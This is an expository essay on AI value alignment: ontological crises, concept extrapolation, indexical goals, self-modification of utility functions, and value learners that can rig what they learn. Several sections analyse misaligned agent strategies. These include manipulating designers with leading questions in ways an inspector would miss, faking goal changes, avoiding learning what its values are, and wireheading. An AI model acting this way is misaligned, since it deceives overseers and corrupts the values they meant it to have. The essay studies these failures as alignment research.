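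The principle needs to be a norm because consistency does not require it. Someone who has just learned what heat is, and is confused about what to value, can come to value the motion of particles, or can end up with no feelings about warmth and no wish to have any. Either later self would be content to stay as she is, and neither could argue the other out of it. Someone arguing for rescue can therefore only appeal to people who are still undecided, by pointing out that it would be odd to end up caring about nothing just because everything has parts. An artificial agent that did not find this odd could drop the value without making any mistake in logic or physics. The argument that agents guard their goals doesn't rule this out either, because it doesn't determine which successor would have the old goal.

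Suppose the species had earlier believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had a moral theory in which caloric was what mattered. It would be silly to look for whatever most resembles caloric in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests that they go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the false theory and rescue that. Likewise, people who thought goodness was whatever God wanted, and then lost their faith, could look for the nearest thing to a god or go back to the moral feelings that had made the theory attractive.

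It is hard to say how far back an agent should look for factual mistakes in the history of its conclusions, and Arbital leaves the question open. Many people came to believe that everyone has equal rights partly because they thought God had created all souls equal. Discarding every conclusion with a factual mistake in its history might discard this one too, but keeping every conclusion might preserve a great deal of prejudice.

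Heat is also an unusually easy case. Pärnpuu argues that matching goals to new ontologies involves several problems, some much harder than others. In the easiest, a "bridge law" connects a term in the old theory to a term in the new one, as with heat in molecular theory. Pain is harder because very different physical states may realize it, in humans and chimpanzees for example, so there may be no single thing to rebind the word to. And some goals turn out to have no object, as when someone asks a system to find his sister and he doesn't have one.

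### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even a good bridge law can leave questions about value open. Once a diamond maximizer learns about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more of them than ordinary carbon-12. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier. The old utility function counted carbon atoms, and the old ontology had only one kind, so neither settles whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

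No experiment can settle whether the agent's new utility function should include carbon-14, because the agent may already know everything about carbon-14. Two new utility functions, one that includes it and one that doesn't, may agree about every outcome the agent could describe in its old ontology. A structural map like de Blanc's would probably translate carbon-14 to "carbon", since nothing else in the old ontology forms the same bonds. That answer is sensible, but the agent would have reached it by measuring similarity without considering whether it was the kind that mattered.

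Designers may also have to choose a unit. If all carbon atoms weigh the same, designers who ask for "as much diamond as possible" don't have to say whether they mean the number of atoms or their total weight. But a carbon-14 atom weighs about a sixth more than a carbon-12 atom, which gives an agent some reason to seek out carbon-14 if it maximizes weight, but not if it counts atoms.

Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of these parts but not all. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" as a certain arrangement of mental parts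 will settle that question, perhaps without noticing it.

This gives designers a reason to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. An agent could first rebind "carbon" to carbon-12, where there is little room for dispute, and ask its programmers about anything else before making large amounts of it. The hard part is recognizing that a case is doubtful, since nothing in the agent's old ontology indicated that the category might split.

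### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later worked on detecting and handling such splits. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the features a goal was built on break down, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the goal past that point. He sees a continuum of cases, from a car painted a new colour, which is still a car, to changes of ontology after which it isn't clear what to do.

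Some old concepts have only one natural successor. Relativity changed the concept of energy, but the new version was clearly continuous with the old. Temperature has at least two successors. One is the quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the other is the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Someone who valued "warmth" might therefore want to heat empty houses, or might want people to feel warm by whatever means. Arbital's example avoids this choice by stipulating that its species cares about warmth in the outside world. Real values seldom come with such a stipulation. People who had grouped the heat of chili peppers with the heat of fireplaces would have to decide whether the two still belonged together.

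In Armstrong's toy example, an AI receives a reward for images with the word "happy" written on them. At first, the word and smiling faces always appear together, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Then the AI becomes able to change the text and can write "happy" under a frowning face. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark that requires a system to detect that the features no longer occur together and to produce several candidates for what the reward was about.

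Most possible splits never matter. Suppose every image in a training set shows either two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", or two ones arranged the same way, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to classify the images, as would hundreds of other details. Armstrong found that new images, even without labels, can show which candidate features are worth considering. If a system meets many images of a zero above a one, it has to decide whether the top or bottom digit determines the label. If it meets digits whose left and right halves don't match, it has to decide which half counts. The new images show that the system needs to make these choices, but not which options match the intended goal.

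Armstrong thinks one of the bigger challenges is getting the right candidate onto the list. If an AI is undecided between videos of happy people and actual happy people, he thinks most of the problem is already solved. Someone could then tell it which to choose, although he regards asking people as a stopgap that won't work for very advanced systems. The AI could also combine the candidates conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms.

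An example shows the appeal of logarithms. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources, and each unit can make either one person happy or ten videos of happy people. If it maximizes the number of happy people plus the number of videos, it will make 100 videos and nobody happy. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers, it will split its resources equally and make five people happy and 50 videos. If the designers cared only about people, half the resources are wasted, but five people are happy instead of none.

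Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a difficulty for this method. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world is always in a state that no past preference has covered. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. Her preference could be extrapolated as wanting a high balance forever, or as wanting one until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance after that. Beyond that length, the two extrapolations are exact opposites, so a compromise between them gives the agent no goal.

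Armstrong conceded that the method doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and called it a placeholder. But he thought an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it, just as people ignore equally baseless hypotheses about nature. When Filan asked how a program would know to do this, Armstrong appealed to simplicity, to the fact that other human values don't flip in this way, and to what people say when asked how they want their values to develop. This is a reasonable answer, but most of it relies on information about people that the original goal doesn't contain, so an agent that had only that goal could not extrapolate safely.

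Armstrong also wants the process to look, in retrospect, like a Bayesian agent learning about its values, though this leaves open whether it is learning or drift. He doesn't think any theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail. He points out that "all men are created equal" led in time to votes for women, which its writers had not intended. He counts this as a successful extrapolation, but he judges it by values that are a product of that change.

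### Values that depend on a broken category

A change of ontology disrupts some values more than others. In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo compares an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Suppose both accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, because he values pleasure no matter who has it. But the egoist's value assumed that exactly one future person would be her, and her new ontology has no such person. Ngo expects a reasonable egoist to start giving some weight to the experiences of people who are "partially" her, which would move her slightly closer to the utilitarian.

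The same change can also make her less prudent. Suppose she weights each later person's pleasure by the degree to which that person is her. If someone in forty years is her only to degree 0.3, she counts a pleasure worth 10 to that person as 3. She would then prefer a pleasure worth 4 today, although she would once have waited. Or she might reject degrees and decide that "me" had always meant this living body. Her egoism would then survive almost intact, but only because she chose a different referent for the word.

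How well a value survives depends on which category the new theory replaces. Parfit's argument breaks up the category of a person but leaves the category of pleasure intact, so it doesn't show that utilitarianism is more robust than egoism in general. Ngo lists coming to believe that consciousness is an illusion as another big ontological shift, which would disrupt a utilitarian's values much more.

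*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) makes a related objection to the claim that thinking more will not incline minds towards any particular values. Some utility functions don't map coherently onto real physics, it argues, so a mind with such a goal may be possible but unstable. If that is right, learning would tend to unsettle some goals more than others. The surviving goals wouldn't necessarily be good ones, since a goal such as maximizing the number of paperclips maps onto physics quite well.

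Similar values can also diverge after the same change of ontology. Ngo imagines two people who both make large sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both then come to see themselves as collections of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They now have to decide whether it counts as coercion when the moral subagent uses strong feelings of guilt to force the others into line. One decides that only coercion of other people matters, and continues to force herself to behave well. The other decides that inner coercion is wrong too, and becomes gentler with himself and less strict in his morals.

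Ngo needs some limit on which reformulations count as reasonable, because otherwise an agent could always pretend that it still had the old ontology and act on its old values. But the standard of reasonableness also uses concepts, such as "belief" and "preference", that a better theory of the mind may replace. Ngo suggests that if different conceptions of rationality converge as ontologies improve, the point of convergence can serve as the standard. He is moderately hopeful that they will converge, and more hopeful than he is about convergence in morality. If conceptions of rationality diverge, there will be no standard by which either opponent of coercion has translated the old value wrongly.

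## Agents that move, copy themselves or rewrite their goals

An agent with the goal "shield the planet I am on at launch" would act the same way if the goal were shortened to "shield the planet I am on", until it moved to another planet.

Suppose the agent is on planet A on Monday, and a freighter will carry it to planet B overnight. Meteors will strike both planets on Wednesday, and there is still only one shield. The agent knows its itinerary, so the journey will teach it nothing. Take two complete histories that differ only in where the shield is on Wednesday. The agent's utility function applies to centred worlds, which here are histories with a marked time (the marked agent can drop out while there is only one):

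| | Marked time: Monday | Marked time: Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Shield over A on Wednesday | 1 | 0 |
| Shield over B on Wednesday | 0 | 1 |

The agent uses the first column on Monday and the second on Tuesday, so its ranking of the two histories reverses overnight. This happens even though the four numbers never change, nobody edits the agent's goal, and the agent discovers nothing.

This is not value drift, provided that a full description of an outcome includes the marked time. It isn't much like learning either, because the agent can predict on Monday, with certainty, that it will favour B on Tuesday. In the hangar, the agent's expected later probability for A had to equal its current probability for A.

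### Paying twice for one shield

The shield starts over A. On Monday the agent can bolt it in place at a cost of 0.05 in utility. Moving it to B on Tuesday costs 0.10 if it is loose and 0.20 if the agent has to cut the bolts first. All costs count equally on both days. On Tuesday the agent will pay either price, because a shield over B is then worth 1 to it. It also has two stronger options on Monday:

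| Monday | Tuesday | Total by Monday's ranking | Total by Tuesday's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Moves the shield to B | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Bolts the shield for 0.05 | Cuts the bolts and moves it to B | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Welds the shield for 0.40, so that moving it would cost 1.50 | Leaves it over A | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Adds a date to its goal for 0.01 | Leaves it over A | 0.99 | −0.01 |

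The bolts are a waste by either day's ranking. By Monday's, the agent has paid 0.05 to protect A and then 0.20 to expose it. If it foresees this, it will skip the bolts and change its goal to "the planet I was on at noon on Monday". The agent that arrives on B will then want the shield over A, and will have no reason to restore the old wording. (The −0.01 is how an agent with the undated goal would have judged the result.)

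The usual argument that agents guard their goals therefore implies that this agent should edit its goal file. An engineer who monitors the file would see no change on the night the agent's ranking of histories reverses, but would get an alarm if the agent edited the file to prevent the reversal.

Even so, Monday's edit may be wrong. It defeats the designers' purpose if they wanted a guard for whichever planet the agent was visiting. If they wanted a guard for the planet it started on, they should have included the date themselves.

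Economists who study impatience know a similar conflict. abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, call it dynamic inconsistency, or conflicting desires over time. Their example is a person who values rewards in proportion to how soon they come, so that $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two. If each sum is divided by the delay in weeks, the $200 is worth almost twice as much as the $100 a year before the first payment (3.77 against 1.92), but half a week before it, the $100 is worth more (200 against 133). "A week from now" is an undated term too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, some preference structures can prompt a series of decisions that serves a person's ongoing concerns very badly. Buying bolts and then cutting them is a small example.

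### Flying to a planet that is already safe

On Monday, the agent identified the planet it was on and kept that planet as the referent when it evaluated later days. Its designers could instead make the rule determine the referent separately for each moment of the history being evaluated. The agent would then gain utility for each day on which the planet it is on *that day* is safe. Each complete history would have the same utility whatever day the agent evaluated it, so the conflict would disappear. On Monday, the agent would already want the shield to be over B on Wednesday, because it will be on B then.

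But such an agent can satisfy its goal by travelling. Suppose an asteroid is heading for A and nothing threatens B. The agent's deflector works nine times in ten, and firing it subtracts 0.05 from the agent's utility, while flying to B subtracts 0.02. Firing the deflector is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and flying to B is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the agent flies to B and leaves A undefended. An agent with the dated goal would value the flight at −0.02, because flying to B would do nothing to protect A.

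Sometimes people want a goal of this kind. Someone who wants the house she lives in to be free of damp can sensibly move to a dry one. But a night watchman who wants the building he is in not to burn down should not be able to satisfy that goal by going home. Designers who want an agent to protect a particular planet need a goal like the watchman's, which still refers to the same place after the agent moves. The phrase "the planet I am on" could express either kind of goal.

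### Two copies in windowless rooms

Suppose technicians copy the agent overnight instead of moving it. One copy wakes up on planet A and the other on planet B, in identical rooms with the shutters closed. They have the same goal text, "the planet I am on", and the same resolution rule. Like Lewis's two gods, each copy could know every impersonal fact about the world and still not know which planet to favour.

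The copies may still agree on what to do. Suppose the shield can save everyone on A but only 60% of the people on B, and each copy's utility is the fraction saved on its own planet. While the shutters are closed, each copy assigns a probability of 0.5 to being on A. Both copies therefore prefer to shield A, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for each of them, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for shielding B.

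Then the shutters open. The copy on B now values a shield over A at 0 and a shield over B at 0.6, so the copies struggle for the controls. If each wins half the time, the value of this to either copy, as judged before the shutters opened, is

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4.

Free evidence has lowered the expected utility of both copies from 0.5 to 0.4, even if the struggle does no damage. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because opening the shutters changes what the other copy does as well as what each copy knows. A copy that could look out alone and had sole control of the shield would have an expected utility of 0.8.

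If the copies cared about each other's planets as much as their own, they would keep the shield over A before and after the shutters opened. Armstrong (2011) argues more generally that agents who don't know which copy they are will decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. He presents his "anthropic decision theory" as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim that it is ideal.

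The best choice also depends on the precise form of the copies' altruism. Suppose the technicians flip a fair coin and make one copy on heads and two on tails. Each copy, without knowing how the coin landed, can exchange 0.6 units of fuel for a ticket that returns 1 unit if it was tails. Because the copies are identical, they all make the same choice. If they care about the total fuel, accepting the exchange loses 0.6 on heads and gains 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on tails, for an average gain of 0.1, so they should accept. If they care about the average fuel per copy, accepting gains only 0.4 on tails, for an average loss of 0.1, so they should refuse. The goal "the planet I am on" doesn't specify how an agent should count its copies.

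### Can selfish values be stable?

The decision theorist Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asked how anyone could design an agent that cares about itself more than about others. He described three designs:

- A *perception* design makes utility depend on the agent's own perceptions, as AIXI's does.
- A *description* design makes utility depend on the world, and includes a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
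- A *narrowing* design starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The copies behind their shutters behave somewhat like the narrowing design. They favour the same planet until they see different skies.

Dai argued that neither the perception design nor the narrowing design is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent of either kind would want to change itself into a different kind of agent. He tests this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it with concrete sums. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being disposed to pay is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45.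 Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai introduced, does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays.

A commenter gave an example that involves copying and doesn't need a perfect predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to give the two units to the other. But the copy will also be an egoist, so it will take the one unit for itself. The original therefore has a reason to stop being an egoist before it is copied.

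The description design avoids these reversals, but Dai thought it couldn't explain human selfishness, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in her brain. Another commenter replied that a pointer would be enough. A number that marks a position in a computer's files still refers to the same data after someone carries the computer to another room, though it would refer to something else on another computer. This is a good answer to how a brain can refer to its owner, but copying the computer and its files produces two pointers to two sets of data. And "the planet I am on" points to something that doesn't travel with the agent, so its referent changes when the agent moves to another planet.

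An agent that finds its values narrowing can try to *freeze* them. Dai expected an AI with the narrowing design to do this by switching itself to the description design with its current values. A person might instead decide the narrowing was a mistake and *rewind* her values to an earlier stage. For the copy on B, freezing means continuing to care about B, while rewinding to before the shutters opened means giving A and B equal weight. Someone who rewinds to before her first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai drew no conclusion about which to choose.

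In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai still listed the inconsistency of indexical values as an open problem. UDT avoids the inconsistency only by using a kind of utility function that cannot represent indexical values, although people seem to have them. A researcher replied that disagreement between copies is like an impatient person's disagreement with his later self. In this view, it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and rational agents should be able to negotiate until they act as one coherent agent. Dai was not persuaded and still considered most of the problems on his list wide open.

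Whether negotiation would work for the two copies depends on when it takes place. While the shutters are closed, each copy expects 0.5 from a binding agreement to shield A and 0.4 from a struggle, so both should sign. Once the shutters are open, the copy on B would get nothing from that agreement and expects 0.3 from a struggle. It might still accept a coin toss to avoid damage, but that only matches the 0.4 expected from a struggle while the shutters were closed. The reply therefore works for agents that foresee the copying and can bind themselves in time. Agents that learn only afterwards that they are copies need some other reason to cooperate.

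### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Agents that can date their terms or freeze their values can also edit themselves in other ways. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the informal argument that agents guard their goals into theorems. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors report. It also chooses its utility function for the next step. A utility function takes the history of actions and percepts and returns a number from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later numbers by a constant factor per step.

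They compare three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, as one agent in the dispute over goal preservation did. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its actions as though changing itself would not affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how changing itself would affect its actions.

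Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug allows it to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose it earns an average of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly, and would earn 0.1 if it no longer cared how it played. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady income of 0.5 is worth 5 in total. The three agents then evaluate the bug as follows:

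| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it while making a good move |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the present move and 0.9 for the careless play that would follow.

The theorems generalize these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the maximum is an optimal policy in any environment. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may modify itself by accident and damage its performance. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in every situation the agent reaches, though it may still rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, while Everitt and colleagues proved that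 no optimal policy for a realistic agent makes harmful changes, even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

The realistic agent preserves its utility function, which maps actions and percepts to numbers. The formal model doesn't represent learning what a value term refers to, because the function's inputs have a fixed format. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that the chess agent might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Hibbard's model-based utility is also a function of the history, so the theorem can cover it. But the function then includes the procedure that matches "John Smith's health" to something in the agent's model, and a realistic agent will preserve that match even if it is a bad one.

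"The planet I am on" can enter the model in two ways. If the rule picks out the referent anew at each step of a history, the agent has a single utility function. A realistic agent will keep that function permanently and go on flying to safe planets. If the rule picks out the referent at the moment of choice, the agent has one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday. A realistic agent that can choose Tuesday's function on Monday will choose Monday's again, so the term will keep referring to the planet it was on that Monday. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem with agents that learn their values: if learning replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The agent in the hangar has no such motive, because what it learns changes only its probabilities.

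### When changing the goal serves the goal

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's percepts don't depend on its changes to itself. This excludes environments where others can read the agent's goals and react to them. Demski and colleagues make a similar "fairness" assumption, that the utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. They sketch a proof that an updateless agent that optimizes its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by assumption the two policies are equally good.

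Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, study environments that are unfair in this sense. They give three conditions that likely account for most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function: it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

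The first condition looks contradictory, because the agent could apparently adopt any behaviour that serves its old utility function better without changing the function. They reply that the better behaviour may include changing the function. Their example is a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes.

Promises are a less exotic case. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Good treatment raises the agent's utility by 10, and giving the reward lowers it by 3. After Alice treats it well, the agent gets 10 if it breaks the promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and treats the agent badly, so it gets 0. If the agent instead lets Alice see that it has added a penalty of 5 for breaking promises to its utility function, breaking the promise would give it only 5. It will therefore keep the promise,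 and Alice can rely on that. The agent gains 7 by its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to blackmail, which an agent can deter by making itself hate giving in. In one example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and makes this known. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

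Unlike the agent's trip to B, these changes cause value drift, and that drift is desirable under the old utility function. Miller and colleagues contrast this with an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Settling the conjecture gives that agent no reason to change its utility function, except perhaps to save memory.

This exception is narrower than the variety of examples suggests, because an agent that could fake the change would usually do better than one that really changed. In Alice's case, a fake penalty earns 10 if she believes it and 0 if she doesn't, so faking beats the real change if the probability that she believes it is above 0.7. Other agents know this and will demand evidence. They will also worry that the agent has hidden a program to restore its old goal later. The changed agent no longer wants to be changed back, so it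 has to use resources to search for such a program. A reputation for honesty can sometimes secure the same cooperation without any change to the agent's goal.

Repeated changes can also ruin the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first agent now opposes making paperclips, after two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time. It could have prevented this by including a clause in the first change to forbid later changes that were worse by its original goal. But a clause that makes its new values easier to discard would also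 make it a less trustworthy ally.

Miller and colleagues make their strongest claim about many evenly matched AI systems that compete for survival and fail to coordinate. Each system can keep gaining a slight advantage by giving more weight to whatever impresses potential allies, until almost nothing remains of its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that such systems might converge on nearly the same utility function, but stress that this is only a possibility.

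At the other extreme, they expect an agent that quickly becomes the most powerful in its environment to keep its utility function unchanged, because it doesn't have to care how others treat it. That is plausible for a goal about paperclips, but an agent whose goal is "the planet I am on" must still account for its later self, which will apply the goal to whichever planet it is on by then, whether or not anyone can observe it. Even an agent with no rivals would then have reason to edit its goal before its first journey.

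## Agents that can influence what a value term comes to mean

An agent can change its goal by editing it. If its designers have left a value term partly undefined, the agent may also be able to change the goal by talking to the people who will decide what the term means.

Armstrong illustrated the problem in a short online post, *Learning values versus learning knowledge*. "Chocolate bar" is extremely hard to define precisely, but an AI that dealt with people would probably learn the concept well enough to know what they meant by it. While the concept is only part of its knowledge, accuracy can only help the AI. Suppose programmers then tell the AI to make chocolate bars, give it an incomplete definition and leave it to learn the rest. Because the AI has to act on the definition, it has a reason to prefer one that makes the bars easy to produce. In Armstrong's extreme case, it counts any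 collection of more than one atom as a chocolate bar. He compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The AI in this story keeps a second concept, "Schocolate bar", for genuine chocolate bars, because knowing about those is still useful. Someone who tested only its knowledge of confectionery would therefore find nothing wrong.

### The objection that the goal is walled off

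Several commenters replied that Armstrong had built the failure into his example. One argued that all definitions are incomplete and that people cope well without exploiting every gap. He made an exception for teenagers, who may empty the wastebasket in their own room and say they have taken out the garbage. Another argued that an AI could misread "chocolate" in its goal while understanding it everywhere else only if designers walled off its goal system from its knowledge. He compared this to building a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a dashboard button, which is possible but takes more work, and nobody has a reason to do it.

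Armstrong answered that programmers have to write an AI's goals before it understands what the symbols in them mean. Even if the AI understood language perfectly from the start, they would still have to program it to follow instructions, and they couldn't do that in ordinary language. He also thought that connecting the goal to the AI's knowledge wasn't enough, because the labels in the goal have to end up with the meaning people want.

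The objection shows that manipulation isn't inevitable, but Armstrong is right that the kind of connection matters. One commenter suggested telling the AI to make things that as many people as possible understand to be chocolate bars, or that the programmer is most likely to have understood to be chocolate bars. Both instructions connect the goal to knowledge about people, but the AI could satisfy the first by persuading people to call gravel chocolate. It couldn't satisfy the second this way, because nothing it says now will change what the programmer had in mind.

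### An honest question and a leading one

Suppose an agent's budget will buy 10 bars that meet a strict definition of "chocolate bar", or 100 that meet only a loose one. Strict bars satisfy both definitions. The agent is 95% confident that its designers favour the strict definition. If it asks them an honest question, they will tell it which they favour. If it asks a leading question, they will say "loose" whatever they had in mind.

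If the agent's goal is to make bars that meet whatever definition the designers adopt, asking the honest question yields an expected 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 bars, while asking the leading question yields 100.

If its goal instead refers to the definition the designers already had in mind, the honest question is again worth 14.5. The answer to the leading question would be "loose" either way, so the agent learns nothing from it and remains 95% confident of the strict definition. It then makes strict bars, because it expects 10 from those and only 0.05 × 100 = 5 from loose ones.

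| What the bars have to satisfy | Honest question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever definition the designers adopt | 14.5 | 100 |
| The definition they already had in mind | 14.5 | 10 |

The second agent would also get 10 bars without asking anything, so it values the honest question at 4.5 bars, as expected of free evidence. The first agent would sacrifice up to 85 bars to ask the leading question instead of the honest one.

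The first agent's values don't drift. Both before and after the conversation, it prefers a world with 100 loose bars and a loose definition to one with 10 strict bars and a strict definition. An inspector looking only for changes in its utilities would miss the manipulation.

An agent that treats the definition as a fact about the past has no motive to ask leading questions. Hibbard's two-stage design can also remove this motive if the designers wrote the agent's specification before it began to act. But the agent will then treat whatever the designers say later as evidence about what they once meant. If they change their minds and say they now want loose bars, it may conclude that they used to want strict ones and keep making those.

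### Value learners

Daniel Dewey proposed a general design for such agents in 2011. His "value learners" assign probabilities to several utility functions and revise them as they gain experience. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Σₕ P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h),

where h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and U is one of the candidate utility functions. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given that history. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the utility functions that the future would support.

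Both agents in the chocolate example fit this formula and differ only in P(U | h). After a leading question and the answer "loose", the first agent gives the loose definition a probability of 1, and the second gives it 0.05. The formula prevents manipulation only if the designers choose P(U | h) well, which requires them to decide how strongly each answer counts as evidence in every conversation the agent might have. The formula is also far too demanding to compute exactly, since the agent has to consider every possible history.

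An agent that judges the future by its current probabilities can prefer not to learn which values are right. Armstrong shows this with an example he calls "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can first ask which is right. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, which it currently values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it currently values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths for 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Dewey's formula corrects this error. Under Dewey's formula, the cake counts as 1 in the future where cake is right and the deaths count as 3 in the future where death is right, so asking is worth 2 on average.

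But suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth only 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it can still get 1.5, so it avoids asking. The agent already knows what it would be told, but its rule for P(U | h) ignores the answer until somebody gives it.

### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives formal conditions that rule out such behaviour. In the paper, a reward function assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) of each reward function R after the complete history hₙ. An environment μ specifies how the world responds to the agent's actions, and ξ is the agent's prior probability distribution over environments.

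A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and hₙ,

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ).

The rule η has the same role as the resolution rule in the hangar. The agent's actions affect what it learns about the environment, but the environment alone determines the reward function.

A weaker condition requires only that the agent be unable to push the process in a predictable direction. Let e(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R, which is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, for every partial history hₘ, the sum

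Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ)

over complete histories hₙ is the same for every policy π, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The first agent in the chocolate example has a riggable process. If it asks honestly, the average is 95% the strict function and 5% the loose one, but if it asks a leading question, the average is the loose function alone.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child will get the same answer whichever parent it asks. If each parent independently has an even chance of saying "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the child's choice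 of parent doesn't change the odds. But it is influenceable, because that choice determines the child's career whenever the parents would disagree. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that causes it to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White's victory is equally likely to be its goal whether or not it takes the action, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will take the action, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

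A stronger condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper rules this out. It requires that for any fact f, action a and utility function u,

E(P(u is correct | f, a)) = P(u is correct | f).

In the chess case, let f be the fact that the coin lands heads, so the agent plays White. The agent's action then changes the probability that it should want White to win from 1 to 0, which violates the condition. Armstrong said it wasn't clear how to design an agent that met the condition, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

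A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother lowers its reward by 1 whichever career is right. It will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking its father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

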